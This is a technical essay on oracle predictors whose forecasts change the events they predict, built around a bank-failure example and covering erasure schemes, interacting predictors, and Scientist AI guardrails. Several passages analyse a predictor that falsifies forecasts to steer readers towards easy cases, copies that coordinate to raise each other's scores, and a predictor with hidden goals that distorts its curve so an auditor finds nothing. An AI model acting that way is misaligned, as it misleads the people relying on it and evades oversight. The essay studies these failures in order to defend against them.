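Assuming that nobody reads the predictor's answer rules out only that answer's influence. If people can get a similar forecast elsewhere, they will react to that one, and a good predictor has to allow for their reaction.

| Route | Who carries the influence | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A second firm publishes its own forecast | Readers of the second firm's forecast | The answer |
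| Somebody repeats an erased question | Readers of the second answer | Training, and so later answers |
| Two firms erase answers at different times | Readers of one firm's answer while the other firm's stays hidden | Training, and so later answers |
| People in the imagined world build a new predictor | Imaginary readers | The answer |
| Copies of one predictor answer alike | Readers of a copy's answer | The answer, and training if people read a copy's answer during scored episodes |

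### Two firms and one bank

Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a predictor about semiconductor prices. Each predictor calculates its answer as if nobody will read it, but still takes into account that people will read the other company's answer.

The same thing can happen with the bank. Suppose firms A and B both forecast its failure. Depositors who see one forecast react according to the earlier formula f, and they treat two identical forecasts as one. If B publishes b, the correct answer for A's predictor is f(b), and if A publishes a, the correct answer for B's is f(a). Both are correct when

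a = f(b) and b = f(a).

If a were smaller than b, then f(a) would be smaller than f(b), because f rises throughout. But f(a) is b and f(b) is a, so b would be smaller than a, which is a contradiction. So the two forecasts must equal the same value p, where p = f(p). The solutions are 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854, the same as the self-consistent answers of a single ordinary predictor. The answer 0.10 was the only correct one when the regulator had the only predictor, but it is no longer correct for either firm.

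Hudson and Treutlein's claim that only self-consistent answers can be equilibria is true of the bank but not of every self-defeating forecast. For example, the chance of a traffic jam on a road might be 1 − f(p) once drivers have read the forecast p. An ordinary predictor then has one self-consistent answer, 0.5. Two predictors that each ignore their own readers can also settle with one on 0.146 and the other on 0.854, because each number is correct if drivers read only the other. If drivers read both and go by the average, the chance of a jam is 0.5 and both forecasts are badly wrong. In this case, the no-effect assumption creates a choice of answers that an ordinary predictor would not have.

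### Where the forecasts settle

If A's predictor starts with 0.10 and the two predictors then take turns responding to each other, their answers follow the same path as the newspaper's repeated forecasts: 0.10, 0.122, 0.133 and so on towards 0.146. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a similar sequence arises if each predictor imagines that it does not exist. Each of two predictors imagines a world with one predictor, each of three imagines a world with two, and so on, so every additional predictor adds a step to the sequence.

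Heitzig proved that if the outcome rises continuously with the forecast, a sequence that starts from the outcome without a forecast cannot cross an unstable answer. More predictors therefore cannot move the bank from 0.10 past 0.5 to 0.854. But the nearest stable answer may be a bad one. In Heitzig's worked example of the startup, the company succeeds with probability 0.4 if nobody gets a forecast, and its stable answers are 0.1 and 0.9. Applying his formula step by step gives the right-hand column:

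| Predictors, each imagining its own absence | Forecast of the bank's failure | Forecast of the startup's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.17 |
| Very many | 0.146 | 0.10 |

As with the newspaper, the result depends on the starting point. If A starts at 0.10 and B at 0.90, and both update at the same time, they swap values in every round and never agree.

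*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a condition that rules out such behaviour. It defines a "reflexivity matrix" whose entry in row i and column j measures how strongly predictor j's output can move predictor i's best answer, so the diagonal holds each predictor's influence on itself. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which the network multiplies a small disturbance each round in the long run. If it is below 1, repeated retraining leads to a single joint equilibrium. If it is above 1, there is no general guarantee, though particular systems may still settle.

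Erasure sets the diagonal to zero but does not necessarily reduce the spectral radius. Let s be the steepest slope of the depositors' reaction. If depositors respond to the average of two ordinary forecasts, all four entries are s/2 and the spectral radius is s. If each predictor assumes its own answer is hidden, it also assumes depositors respond only to the other forecast. The diagonal entries are then 0, the other two are s, and the spectral radius is still s. For the nervous depositors, s is 1.2, so the condition fails with or without erasure. For the calmer ones, s is 0.9, and both firms end up at about 0.126.

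Mahrous and Di Pietro warn that these entries are hard to measure, since each describes a response to forecasts that perhaps nobody has made, and a common shock can look like influence. Farina and Perdomo (2026) need no such measurements in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They assume that every predictor uses a no-regret method, one that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. Retraining on the whole history can have this property. They prove that a random draw from the predictors' joint history is then stable on average, however many predictors there are and however strong their influence. This prevents a runaway process but does not ensure a safe outcome, since the theorem is satisfied equally well by two firms that always publish 0.854 and by two that always publish 0.146.

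### Asking again after an erasure

The influence can return even with only one firm. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second predictor the same question after an erasure. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two answers, the first predictor's best answer is E(F | E₁), but the user wants E(F | E₁, E₂). Suppose each answer has a 0.01 chance of erasure. The second predictor's score counts only if its answer is erased too, so it answers 0.10. People usually read that answer, which raises the bank's risk to 0.122. The first predictor should therefore answer 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.122, or about 0.122.

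The effect can be larger if the regulator repeats the question to the same predictor, because the predictor then learns from the effects of its own answers. Let r be the share of erased questions that somebody asks again and gets a readable answer to. If the predictor gives the same answer p both times, its training settles where

p = (1 − r) × 0.10 + r × f(p).

| Share of erased questions repeated and read | Answers that training can settle on |
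|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 |
| 0.9 | 0.137 |
| 0.99 | 0.145 or 0.833 |

The high answer appears only when r exceeds about 0.96. Repeating an erased question occasionally does little harm here, but repeating almost every one defeats the purpose of the design. The threshold depends on how strongly depositors react, which the regulator may not know, so a strict ban on repeats is safer.

But a ban is hard to enforce. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to want all their answers and to ask again in other words. The regulator might ask how much money depositors will withdraw, or what the bank's shares will cost in December. Either answer would reveal much of what the erasure hid, and a filter for identical wording would miss both questions.

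Armstrong and O'Rourke's design partly solves this, because it allows several questions within one erasure and adds their scores together. The regulator could submit all her questions about the bank as a batch, so that the device hides either all the answers or none. But she would have to think of them all beforehand, and colleagues with access to the same predictor would have to follow the same rule.

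### Erasures that do not coincide

A commenter under Dai's post on erasure pointed out that separate groups might train predictors this way without coordinating their random numbers. Another participant vaguely agreed but asked for a specific example, and the two firms are one. If each firm independently erases one answer in a hundred, people can read B's forecast in 99 percent of the episodes that train A's predictor. A's training data are like those of a regulator who repeats 99 percent of her erased questions, and both firms can end up near 0.833.

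Each firm keeps its own hidden answer from affecting the labels, as Dai requires. But each firm's labels depend on the other firm's predictor, which has learned from labels that depended on the first firm's predictor.

The commenter proposed shared randomness. Both firms could lock in their answers, then draw one random number to decide whether to publish both or neither. Every erased episode would then show what happens when nobody reads either forecast, and both predictors would learn to forecast 0.10. Coordination matters more as the number of firms grows. If five firms each erased 1 percent of their answers independently, all five would erase their answers to the same question about once in 10 billion questions. With a shared draw, they would do so about once in a hundred.

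Every influential forecaster would have to take part in the draw, including firms that could profit by publishing while their rivals stay silent. The draw would also have to cover whole topics instead of single questions, since a forecast of the bank's share price can substitute for a forecast of its failure. A forecast published last month may still affect depositors after this month's is erased. And if every firm stops publishing forecasts about one bank at the same time, people may notice and reach their own conclusions.

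### A new predictor in the imagined world

If the question supposes that the predictor does not exist, people in the imagined world may build a new one, so the influence can return without a rival or a repeated question. Hudson and Treutlein point out that the new predictor would also answer as if it did not exist, which creates a chain of predictors, and the answers pass back along it until they settle on a self-consistent one. The imagined people who read these predictions distort the original predictor's answer even if every training label was clean.

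The length of the chain depends on how long it takes to build a new predictor. Suppose the question covers a year and building takes three months. There is time for three useful replacements, finished after three, six and nine months. The third answers 0.10, since nobody could finish another before the year ends. The second answers 0.122, the first 0.133, and the original 0.139. For a question about next week, the chain would not start. The chain becomes a serious problem when people can quickly copy a predictor or train a new one.

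Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only a world where predictors cannot exist avoids all these interactions. A less drastic assumption is that predictors exist but nobody reads their answers. People in that world would have no reason to build another predictor, since its answers would also go unread. Unlike a world without predictors, training can approximate this one, because a shared erasure briefly produces it among the firms that take part. Hudson and Treutlein's conclusion therefore seems too strong where a few known firms supply most of the forecasts.

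### Predictors that recognise their copies

Suppose firms A and B run copies of the same predictor, and each copy's answers are erased independently of the other's. A copy is scored only when its own answer is hidden, and at those times people can usually read the other copy's answer. Each copy can therefore influence readers in ways that raise the other's score, but not its own. An online post, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, argues that such predictors might raise each other's scores without communicating, because each would reason that the other, being similar, will probably do as it does.

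In the bank example, this reasoning completely cancels the effect of the erasure. If both copies give the same answer, and we ignore the rare double erasures, each has the same expected squared error as an ordinary predictor whose answer people read. The best-scoring common answers are therefore still 0.032 and 0.968. A predictor that treated its copy's answer as fixed would choose neither. If the copy gave 0.968, the best answer would be f(0.968), or about 0.898. Ordinary gradient descent also holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts the answer, so it would not directly reward the exchange.

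*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of reasoning seem less exotic. It studies idealised agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about similar agents, such as other instances of the same base model. The paper also shows that a prior favouring simple worlds leads to this behaviour, because a world containing similar agents has a shorter description. However, these agents choose actions to earn reward. A predictor could learn that its copies behave alike, and so forecast them better, without using that knowledge to pick a convenient answer.

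Copies can cause problems even if neither tries to cooperate. A commenter on the online post describes two predictors, one for share prices and one for crop yields, that each simulate the world without themselves. Each simulation still contains the other predictor, so their answers depend on each other. Myopia does not prevent this, because neither predictor is planning anything.

The commenter suggests that each predictor suppose its own algorithm outputs nothing, and delete the output of every simulated process with the same logical structure. With two copies forecasting the bank, the answer then returns to 0.10. But this method needs a definition of when two computations have the same structure, and a rival firm's predictor with a different design might not meet it. Another commenter objected that the person asking would first need to include the other predictor in the model.

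A second predictor can also be useful. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers predictors that forecast the results of possible actions and compete for accuracy, so that one's gain is the other's loss. It proves that such predictors have no incentive to influence which action people take. Two copies that both answered 0.968 would make the bank easier to forecast, but neither would gain on the other. In a toy experiment, training predictors this way removed manipulative forecasts faster and more thoroughly than taking away the incentive for them. The competition does not determine which self-consistent answer the predictors give, because equal forecasts always tie.

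### A safety argument for one predictor

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact. Their design treats a released answer as an intervention, which gives a single predictor a unique forecast for each answer it might release. With two predictors, each one's forecast also depends on what the other will release.

Their guardrail shows why checking each forecast separately may not be enough. Suppose each firm's guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of the bank's failure by more than 1, and both firms are about to publish 0.854. If B stayed silent, A's forecast would raise the probability of failure from 0.10 to 0.854 and the log-odds by about 4, so A's guardrail would withhold it. But if B is going to publish anyway, A's forecast doesn't change the probability, so A's guardrail allows it.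 B's guardrail allows B's forecast for the same reason. Both forecasts are then published and the bank will probably fail, even though each guardrail worked as designed. To prevent this, the firms would have to compare publishing both forecasts with publishing neither, which requires them to share answers before release.

Training has a similar gap, because both firms can satisfy consequence invariance while their predictors learn from the effects of each other's answers. A knows what it published, but it may not know what B sold privately to investors. Failures caused by B's forecasts would then look like ordinary ones in A's records, and both firms' forecasts could again climb towards 0.146 over successive training runs. A shared register of forecasts would let both firms correct for this if it included the private ones.

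## Accuracy once the answer is read, and questions that allow for reading

The answer to a no-effect query describes a world in which nobody reads it, so a regulator who reads it is no longer in that world. Heitzig objects that people usually ask questions because they intend to read the replies, so the premise is already false when the question is asked. Heitzig argues that the answer therefore describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what readers come to believe.

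For the bank in the earlier example, the error is small, since publishing 0.10 raises the probability of failure only to 0.122. The error grows quickly for weaker banks. If depositors react along the same S-shaped curve, and the risk again cannot exceed 0.90, a bank with a 0.20 risk of failure when nobody reads the prediction has a 0.27 risk once people have read "0.20". For a bank that starts at 0.30, the risk rises to 0.43 once people have read "0.30".

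Despite the objection, 0.10 is the right answer to the question the regulator asked, and she needs it to work out how much damage publication does. Whether the mismatch matters depends on what she wants the number for.

### When the mismatch matters

Reading a forecast can't change the date of an eclipse or the amount of rain that falls tomorrow, so a no-effect query about such events loses no accuracy when people read the answer. Forecasts over a short period can come close to this. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland whose forecasters looked only a short way ahead, so that new public-health measures would hardly affect the predicted numbers.

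People make some forecasts hoping to be proved wrong. If epidemiologists predict a steep rise in infections, officials may restrict gatherings and prevent it. The officials wanted to know what would happen if they did nothing. A no-effect query comes close to answering that, but officials who never see the forecast might still act on reports from hospitals. A question about the effects of inaction should therefore include inaction as an assumption, for example by specifying that nobody takes new measures.

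The objection has most force when people plan around the published number. A deposit insurer that sets money aside for 100 failures in every thousand banks will run short when 122 fail. Investors who read a price forecast want to know what the price will be after other investors have read the forecast too. These readers need a forecast that remains correct after publication. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to provide one, or a substitute for it.

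### Asking about every possible output

Instead of assuming that the output has no effect, one can ask what would follow from each output in turn. Fornasiere and colleagues describe questions of roughly this form: you may in fact answer differently, but how likely would the event be if you were to output q? In the notation of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor's reply is

Q(y | x, do(output = q)),

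where y is the event and x is the context. For the bank, the replies trace out the whole curve of depositors' reactions. The output can also be a symbol meaning "no prediction", for which the reply is 0.10. The no-effect query is therefore one member of this family.

Each of these questions has a single answer, because q is part of the question and the reply does not have to match it. In the imagined case, people read q but never see the reply, so the predictor cannot make its reply more accurate by influencing anyone. This is also true of a no-effect query, but here the imagined readers do see a forecast.

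Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to be trained to answer these questions correctly. It has to treat q as an intervention, so q may change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. For example, if somebody simply types in 0.854, that isn't evidence that the bank has been hiding losses. Developers could teach this distinction by generating practice questions with do(...) from sampled pieces of causal models.

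The requirement also applies if, during training, the system simulates chains of events in which an output affects what happens next and uses the results to update the predictor. No learning signal may pass back through the simulated output. Otherwise, training could reduce the predictor's error by shifting the output towards values that make the simulated events easier to predict.

A list of replies is not yet a forecast that a newspaper can print. For that, Bengio and colleagues add a consistency constraint:

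q = Q(y | x, do(output = q)).

This is the familiar condition for a self-consistent answer, except that the predictor supplies only the right-hand side. The scaffold, ordinary code around the predictor, searches for a q that satisfies the equation, and it may find several or none.

It finds no correct forecast for a weaker bank that fails with probability 0.60 without a government rescue and 0.02 with one. The government rescues the bank whenever the published forecast is 0.50 or more, so no published forecast can be correct, as with the deposit guarantee in an earlier example.

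In such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the constraint. With two decimal places, that is 0.49, which is off by 0.11, whereas 0.50 is off by 0.48. But 0.49 is just too low to trigger the rescue, so the bank fails with probability 0.60. A scaffold that minimised harm would publish 0.50 or more, which would trigger the rescue but be far too high as a forecast.

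The ordinary bank has three solutions: 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Their examples include measures of calibration, the size of any remaining mismatch in the constraint, and a preference for the candidate with the lowest predicted harm. Calibration cannot distinguish the three solutions, since each is exactly right once a newspaper prints it. The other two criteria give different answers. If the harm is the bank's failure, the lowest-harm rule gives 0.146. The smallest-mismatch rule gives 0.5, but only because the system stores outputs as binary fractions of limited length, which can represent 0.5 exactly but can only approximate the irrational numbers that round to 0.146 and 0.854.

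Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest picking the answer that commits least about the future, as a way to choose without regard to consequences. If "commits least" means farthest from certainty, this rule also gives 0.5, and publishing 0.5 would raise failures from 100 to 500 per thousand banks. The rule can therefore lead to very bad outcomes unless a guardrail stops the forecast. The lowest-harm rule does better for the bank, but somebody has to specify the harm first.

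### Reporting the smallest self-consistent set

Heitzig would avoid choosing among the solutions by reporting a set of probabilities. Requiring only that the outcome after publication lie somewhere in the set is too weak, because the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement and gives no information. Choosing the smallest set that qualifies doesn't work either, because there may be no single smallest set. In Heitzig's example of a startup, 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-consistent forecasts of success, so the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 each meet the requirement, and neither is smaller.

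Heitzig's stronger requirement takes account of readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who hears "between 0.1 and 0.9" may decide to rely on the upper half of the range. Let f(C′) be the probability of the event after the predictor reports the set C′. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Whichever subset of the set readers adopt, the resulting probability is still in the set, and every value in the set can arise this way. The subsets include the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer, so f of the empty set is the probability without a forecast.

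Several sets may satisfy this equation, but one of them is contained in all the others. To see why, let F(C) be the set of all outcomes f(C′) for subsets C′ of C. Enlarging C keeps all its existing subsets, so it never removes anything from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a map has a least fixed point, meaning a smallest set with F(C) = C. Unlike the usual argument for a self-consistent number, the theorem does not require outcomes to change smoothly with the forecast.

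The weaker bank shows how to find this set. Without a forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.60, so the set includes 0.60. Reporting 0.60 triggers the rescue, which lowers the probability to 0.02, so the set also includes 0.02. Reporting 0.02 brings the probability back to 0.60. If the predictor reports both numbers, the government either rescues the bank or doesn't, so the probability is still 0.02 or 0.60. This adds no new values, so the answer is the set {0.02, 0.60}, which is accurate even though no single forecast could be.

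Sometimes the procedure approaches a value without reaching it, as when the ordinary bank's repeated forecasts approach 0.146. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which include the limits of such sequences. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the procedure stops at once with a single number.

Without a forecast, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4. It has three self-consistent forecasts, one of which, 0.8, is unstable. If the predictor reports a range, the founder reacts to its midpoint as she would to a single number, but the ambiguity also unsettles her. This pulls the probability of success back towards 0.4, more strongly when the range is wider. For example, a report of "0.1 to 0.9" leads to success with probability 0.41.

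The smallest self-consistent set then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated values up to 0.40. It includes the pessimistic forecast 0.1 but not the optimistic forecasts 0.8 and 0.9, because the procedure starts at 0.4, below the unstable value 0.8, and moves down from there. Heitzig also defines an even-handed version, which starts from 0.4 together with all the self-consistent numbers. For the startup, this version gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

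So the founder receives either a gloomy answer or a very vague one. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. Someone other than the predictor has to make it, and for this company it determines whether the report mentions the possibility of success at 0.9.

Requiring the answer to be an interval removes the scattered values, and often simplifies the calculation. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-consistent value that one reaches by starting there and repeatedly updating the forecast. For the ordinary bank, it is the interval from 0.10 to 0.146. The theorem has two conditions:

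- The outcome must change continuously with a single published number and never fall as that number rises.
- Publishing a range must not lead to an outcome outside those that the individual numbers in the range would produce.

The bank's curve meets the first condition, but the second is an assumption about depositors. If it holds, publishing the interval must lead to a failure probability between 0.122 and 0.146, because single forecasts between 0.10 and 0.146 all lead to probabilities in that range. The failure probability can then be 0.10 only if nobody reads the report. The interval runs from the answer to the no-effect query, 0.10, up to the nearest answer that stays accurate once published, 0.146.

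Depositors might well break the second condition, because a vague answer about a bank can itself be alarming. Between 0.146 and 0.5, the bank's failure probability is never more than about 0.027 below the published forecast. If publishing any range, however narrow, added 0.03 to the risk, the upper end of the interval would rise from 0.146 to about 0.91. An answer of "0.10 to 0.91" would be accurate but of little use to the regulator.

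Sets also require more of the predictor. With two decimal places, there are 101 possible single forecasts but 5,151 intervals, counting single numbers as intervals of zero width. Under the theorem's conditions, the predictor needs to know only how people react to single numbers, but checking the second condition requires knowing how they react to ranges. Heitzig would have a neural network estimate these reactions and separate code search for the set, much as in the scaffold of Bengio and colleagues. The network's score would depend on what happened after each report, and the Scientist AI design does not allow this within a training run.

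### Forecasting the result of each response

A third approach gives a separate forecast for each way readers might respond. Boeken and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified epidemic in which officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A plain forecast cannot be correct, because officials prevent the infections if the probability is high and let them happen if it is low. A conditional forecast predicts many infections without distancing and few with it, and it is still correct after the officials read it and choose distancing. Boeken and colleagues point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it predicts temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution.

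The conditional forecast for the weaker bank is 0.60 without a rescue and 0.02 with one. For the ordinary bank, we can read the S-shaped part of the formula as the probability of a bank run. The conditional forecast is then 0.10 without a run and 0.90 with one, and it is correct whatever the newspaper publishes.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed response, and if no hidden cause affects both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that the approach is unreliable otherwise. If a causal diagram contains any other path from the forecast to the outcome, some situation that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast. For the weaker bank, a rescue would be the wrong response to list if depositors also read the forecast and withdrew their money.

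*Joint Scoring Rules* gives a more everyday example, in which a professor asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants without specifying the dish. The forecast can still influence what she orders. For instance, she might order something cheap if she expects a poor meal. A more detailed list of responses leaves less room for such influence, but it is longer. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that a user can search a long list efficiently by repeatedly dividing it in half and asking what would happen if she continued with each half. About ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

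Conditional forecasts suit readers who control the response, such as a government deciding whether to rescue a bank. They are less useful when the response is a panic among thousands of depositors, which nobody controls. A deposit insurer that learns the risk is 0.10 or 0.90, depending on whether depositors panic, still cannot work out how much money to set aside. It also needs the probability of a run, which again depends on what people read.

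The predictor also has a new incentive to steer readers towards the response it can forecast best, because only the forecast for the response they choose is tested. For example, a predictor that is bad at predicting traffic jams on Route A could falsely forecast a terrible jam there. The drivers would then all take Route B, where the predictor does well, and nobody would find out what would have happened on Route A.

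Boeken and colleagues illustrate this incentive with a numerical example adapted from earlier work. To apply it to the bank, suppose rescue plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25, and the regulator chooses the plan with the higher forecast. If the predictor is honest, she chooses plan A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it forecasts plan B correctly but claims that plan A would succeed with probability 0.20, she chooses plan B, which halves the bank's chance of survival but lowers the expected squared error to about 0.19.

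No ordinary scoring rule avoids this in general. Boeken and colleagues prove it with a case where readers respond to the correct forecast with an action whose result is hard to predict, and to one particular false forecast with an action whose result is easy to predict. The false forecast then gets the better score. They discuss several ways to fix the problem.

One remedy is to reward the predictor for how well things turn out for the reader. In the rescue example, the honest forecast then earns 0.5 on average and the false one earns 0.25. This reward alone does not make the probabilities accurate, since many false forecasts would also lead the regulator to plan A. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to ever outweigh the difference between two plans. This works in theory, but it gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, which the Scientist AI design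 is meant to avoid. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that what a person wants is often hard to specify, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes the person's wishes or their ability to report them honestly.

Another cure is to stop rewarding predictors for easy cases. If an event has probability r and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term measures the predictor's mistake. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and a predictor that steers readers towards easy cases gains only from that term. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the first term alone. Nobody knows r, but one can estimate the term from repeated cases. If n cases receive the same forecast and a share s of them turn out positive, the estimate is

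(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

For example, if 14 of 100 banks with a forecast of 0.10 fail, the estimated mistake is 0.0016 − 0.0012, or about 0.0004. The estimate is correct on average with as few as two cases, though very noisy. It also works for unconditional forecasts. Exaggerating the bank's risk from 0.854 to 0.968 would no longer improve the score, but all three self-consistent forecasts would tie with a score of zero.

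In the rescue example, this score removes the reward for a false forecast about plan A but does not penalise the forecast, because the regulator never tries plan A. The score rewards accurate forecasts about every plan only if the regulator sometimes chooses each one. If she does, a single round of retraining on enough data also finds the correct conditional forecasts, because they do not depend on what anyone published. The forecasts therefore do not drift from round to round as the newspaper's did.

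*Joint Scoring Rules* offers another solution, which is to have two predictors compete. Each predictor's score is the other's squared error minus its own. If the regulator judges each plan by the more favourable forecast, she still chooses plan A when one predictor understates it at 0.20 and the other truthfully gives 0.50. The dishonest predictor's expected error is 0.34 and the honest one's is 0.25, so the dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.09. The paper also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can reliably lead the user to her preferred action. It concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

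The proof assumes that both predictors have the same information. If one has none and always answers 0.50, the incentive can return. Suppose the regulator averages the two forecasts, which is safe when both predictors are well informed. If the informed predictor reports 0.20 for plan A, the average for A falls to 0.35, below the 0.375 for plan B. The regulator then chooses B, and the informed predictor gains about 0.06 over the uninformed one. It would have gained nothing by reporting honestly.

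A predictor trained only on a fixed dataset, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would not receive any of these scores, so its training would not reward it for steering anyone towards Route B. The predictor might still be wrong about responses that are rare in its data. If governments have always rescued their largest banks, past records contain little evidence about what happens when they do not.

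### Comparing the answers

For the ordinary bank, the four kinds of question give these results:

| Question | Is there exactly one answer? | Answer | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if nobody reads the output? | Yes, if the assumption is possible given the data | 0.10 | One estimate, for the unread case |
| What if the output is q, for each q? | One for each q, but several or none may be self-consistent | 0.146, if the scaffold prefers less harm | The whole reaction curve, and the scaffold's rule |
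| Which is the smallest self-consistent interval? | Yes | 0.10 to 0.146 | The reaction curve, and the assumption about ranges |
| What follows from each response? | Yes, if the responses carry all the influence | 0.10 without a run, 0.90 with one | The list of responses, and estimates for those that rarely occur |

A small error can do much more damage with some questions than with others. Suppose the predictor overstates every failure probability by 0.028. The answer to the no-effect query becomes 0.128, and the conditional forecast becomes 0.128 without a run and 0.928 with one, so neither is off by more than the original error. But the consistency constraint loses its low and middle solutions, leaving only one at about 0.91. If the scaffold publishes that solution, the bank fails with probability 0.88. The interval becomes 0.128 to 0.91, which is far too wide, but the regulator can at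 least see from it that something is unstable.

A predictor with hidden goals could exploit the same weakness. Moving the final choice into the scaffold prevents the predictor from picking 0.91 directly, but the predictor could get the same result by slightly distorting the curve. An auditor who read the scaffold's code would find nothing wrong. The scaffold should therefore at least check whether small changes in the curve would change its choice, and withhold the forecast if they would.

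The answers also have to be tested differently. A self-consistent forecast can be checked against what happens after it is published. If newspapers print 0.146 for each of 1,000 banks, about 146 should fail. Even if they do, the rest of the curve could be wrong, or a better forecast could have been available. A conditional forecast can be tested only for the responses readers actually make, and a no-effect answer can be tested only in cases where the output is erased at random.

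The no-effect query or a conditional forecast is usually better for a warning, since the reader wants to know what happens without a response. Someone who has to plan around a published figure needs a self-consistent forecast or an interval, despite the greater risk of error. The regulator can also ask more than one question. If the bank fails with probability 0.10 when nobody reads a forecast and 0.146 when people read the best available one, publication will cause about 46 extra failures per thousand such banks, and she can weigh those failures before deciding whether to let the newspaper publish the forecast.

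## Deciding whether to release the answer

Before the regulator lets a newspaper publish the answer to her no-effect query, somebody has to work out what effects publication would have. The query doesn't cover those effects, because it assumes that nobody reads the answer. Publishing the correct answer of 0.10 for the ordinary bank does little damage. But if a user asks whether a recipe yields a poison, a correct answer could help somebody kill people, and the no-effect assumption does nothing to prevent that.

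In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues add a separate check, in which a second instance of the Scientist AI receives the answer and estimates whether showing it to people would cause harm or violate ethical rules. The second instance cannot alter the answer, so the system either shows it unchanged or withholds it. For example, the system would withhold an election forecast if publishing it would influence the vote.

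A separate release check can withhold the predictor's estimate but not change it, so any published number is the real estimate. If a single calculation weighed accuracy against consequences, a published 0.10 could mean that the predictor's estimate was 0.10, or that it was 0.30 and a lower number seemed safer.

### Comparing release with silence

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues turns the check into a calculation. People first choose a harmful event, H, and a threshold, α. The system then handles each question as follows:

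1. The predictor produces a candidate answer, q.
2. It estimates the probability of H if the system releases q.
3. It estimates the probability of H if the system instead returns the "no prediction" symbol.
4. The scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts the figure for "no prediction" from the figure for release.
5. If the difference is α or more, the scaffold withholds q and returns the symbol.

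In symbols, the difference is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(output = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(output = no prediction)),

where logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and c is the context, which may include earlier questions. If releasing the answer would make H less likely, Δ counts as zero.

Both estimates use interventions because conditioning on the answer's release would tend to make them too low. The scaffold releases only answers that seem harmless, so learning that it released an answer would be evidence that the answer was harmless.

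LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example. A user asks how likely it is that steps X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor's answer is 55 percent, and the check finds a 30 percent risk of a harmful event if the user learns this. LawZero does not specify the risk without an answer, so suppose it is 1 percent. Then

Δ = ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75.

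Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. A threshold of 1 allows a factor of at most 2.7, so the system returns "no prediction".

LawZero calls a 30 percent risk clearly too high where a deadly toxin is involved. But the formula measures only what the release adds, so the result depends heavily on the baseline:

| Risk with no prediction | Risk after release | Δ | Action with a threshold of 1 |
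|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Release |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.94 | Release |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | Withhold |

If the risk were already 20 percent, the user would get the answer even though it would raise the risk to 30 percent. Log-odds work well for rare disasters, because a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 is a large change in log-odds. They work less well when the risk is already high, so designers may also want to limit the added probability.

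### When a refusal does harm

"No prediction" is also a no-effect assumption. The regulator included her no-effect assumption in the question, while the scaffold uses "no prediction" as a baseline for measuring harm. The two imaginary worlds differ slightly, because in the scaffold's version the user sees the symbol and knows that the system gave no answer.

A refusal can be informative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 banks are weak and fail with probability 0.60, while the others fail with probability 0.02. The guardrail withholds every forecast for a weak bank, and a random device erases one in a hundred of the other forecasts. Of the roughly 60 banks without a forecast, about 30 will fail even if depositors do not react. A depositor who knows how the system works will find a missing forecast as alarming as a published failure probability of 0.50. More erasures would hide the refusals better. If the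 device erased one in ten of the other forecasts, only about 22 percent of the banks without a forecast would fail.

Such alarm also raises the baseline. If the ordinary bank's depositors react to a missing forecast as they would to a forecast of 0.50, the bank fails with probability 0.50 after a refusal. Publishing 0.70 would raise this to 0.727, making Δ 0.98, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would allow it. Measured from the original risk of 0.10, the difference would be 3.18. The guardrail's calculation is correct, because withholding the forecast is dangerous by this point. The damage began when depositors learned that the regulator had asked, which she could prevent by keeping her questions confidential.

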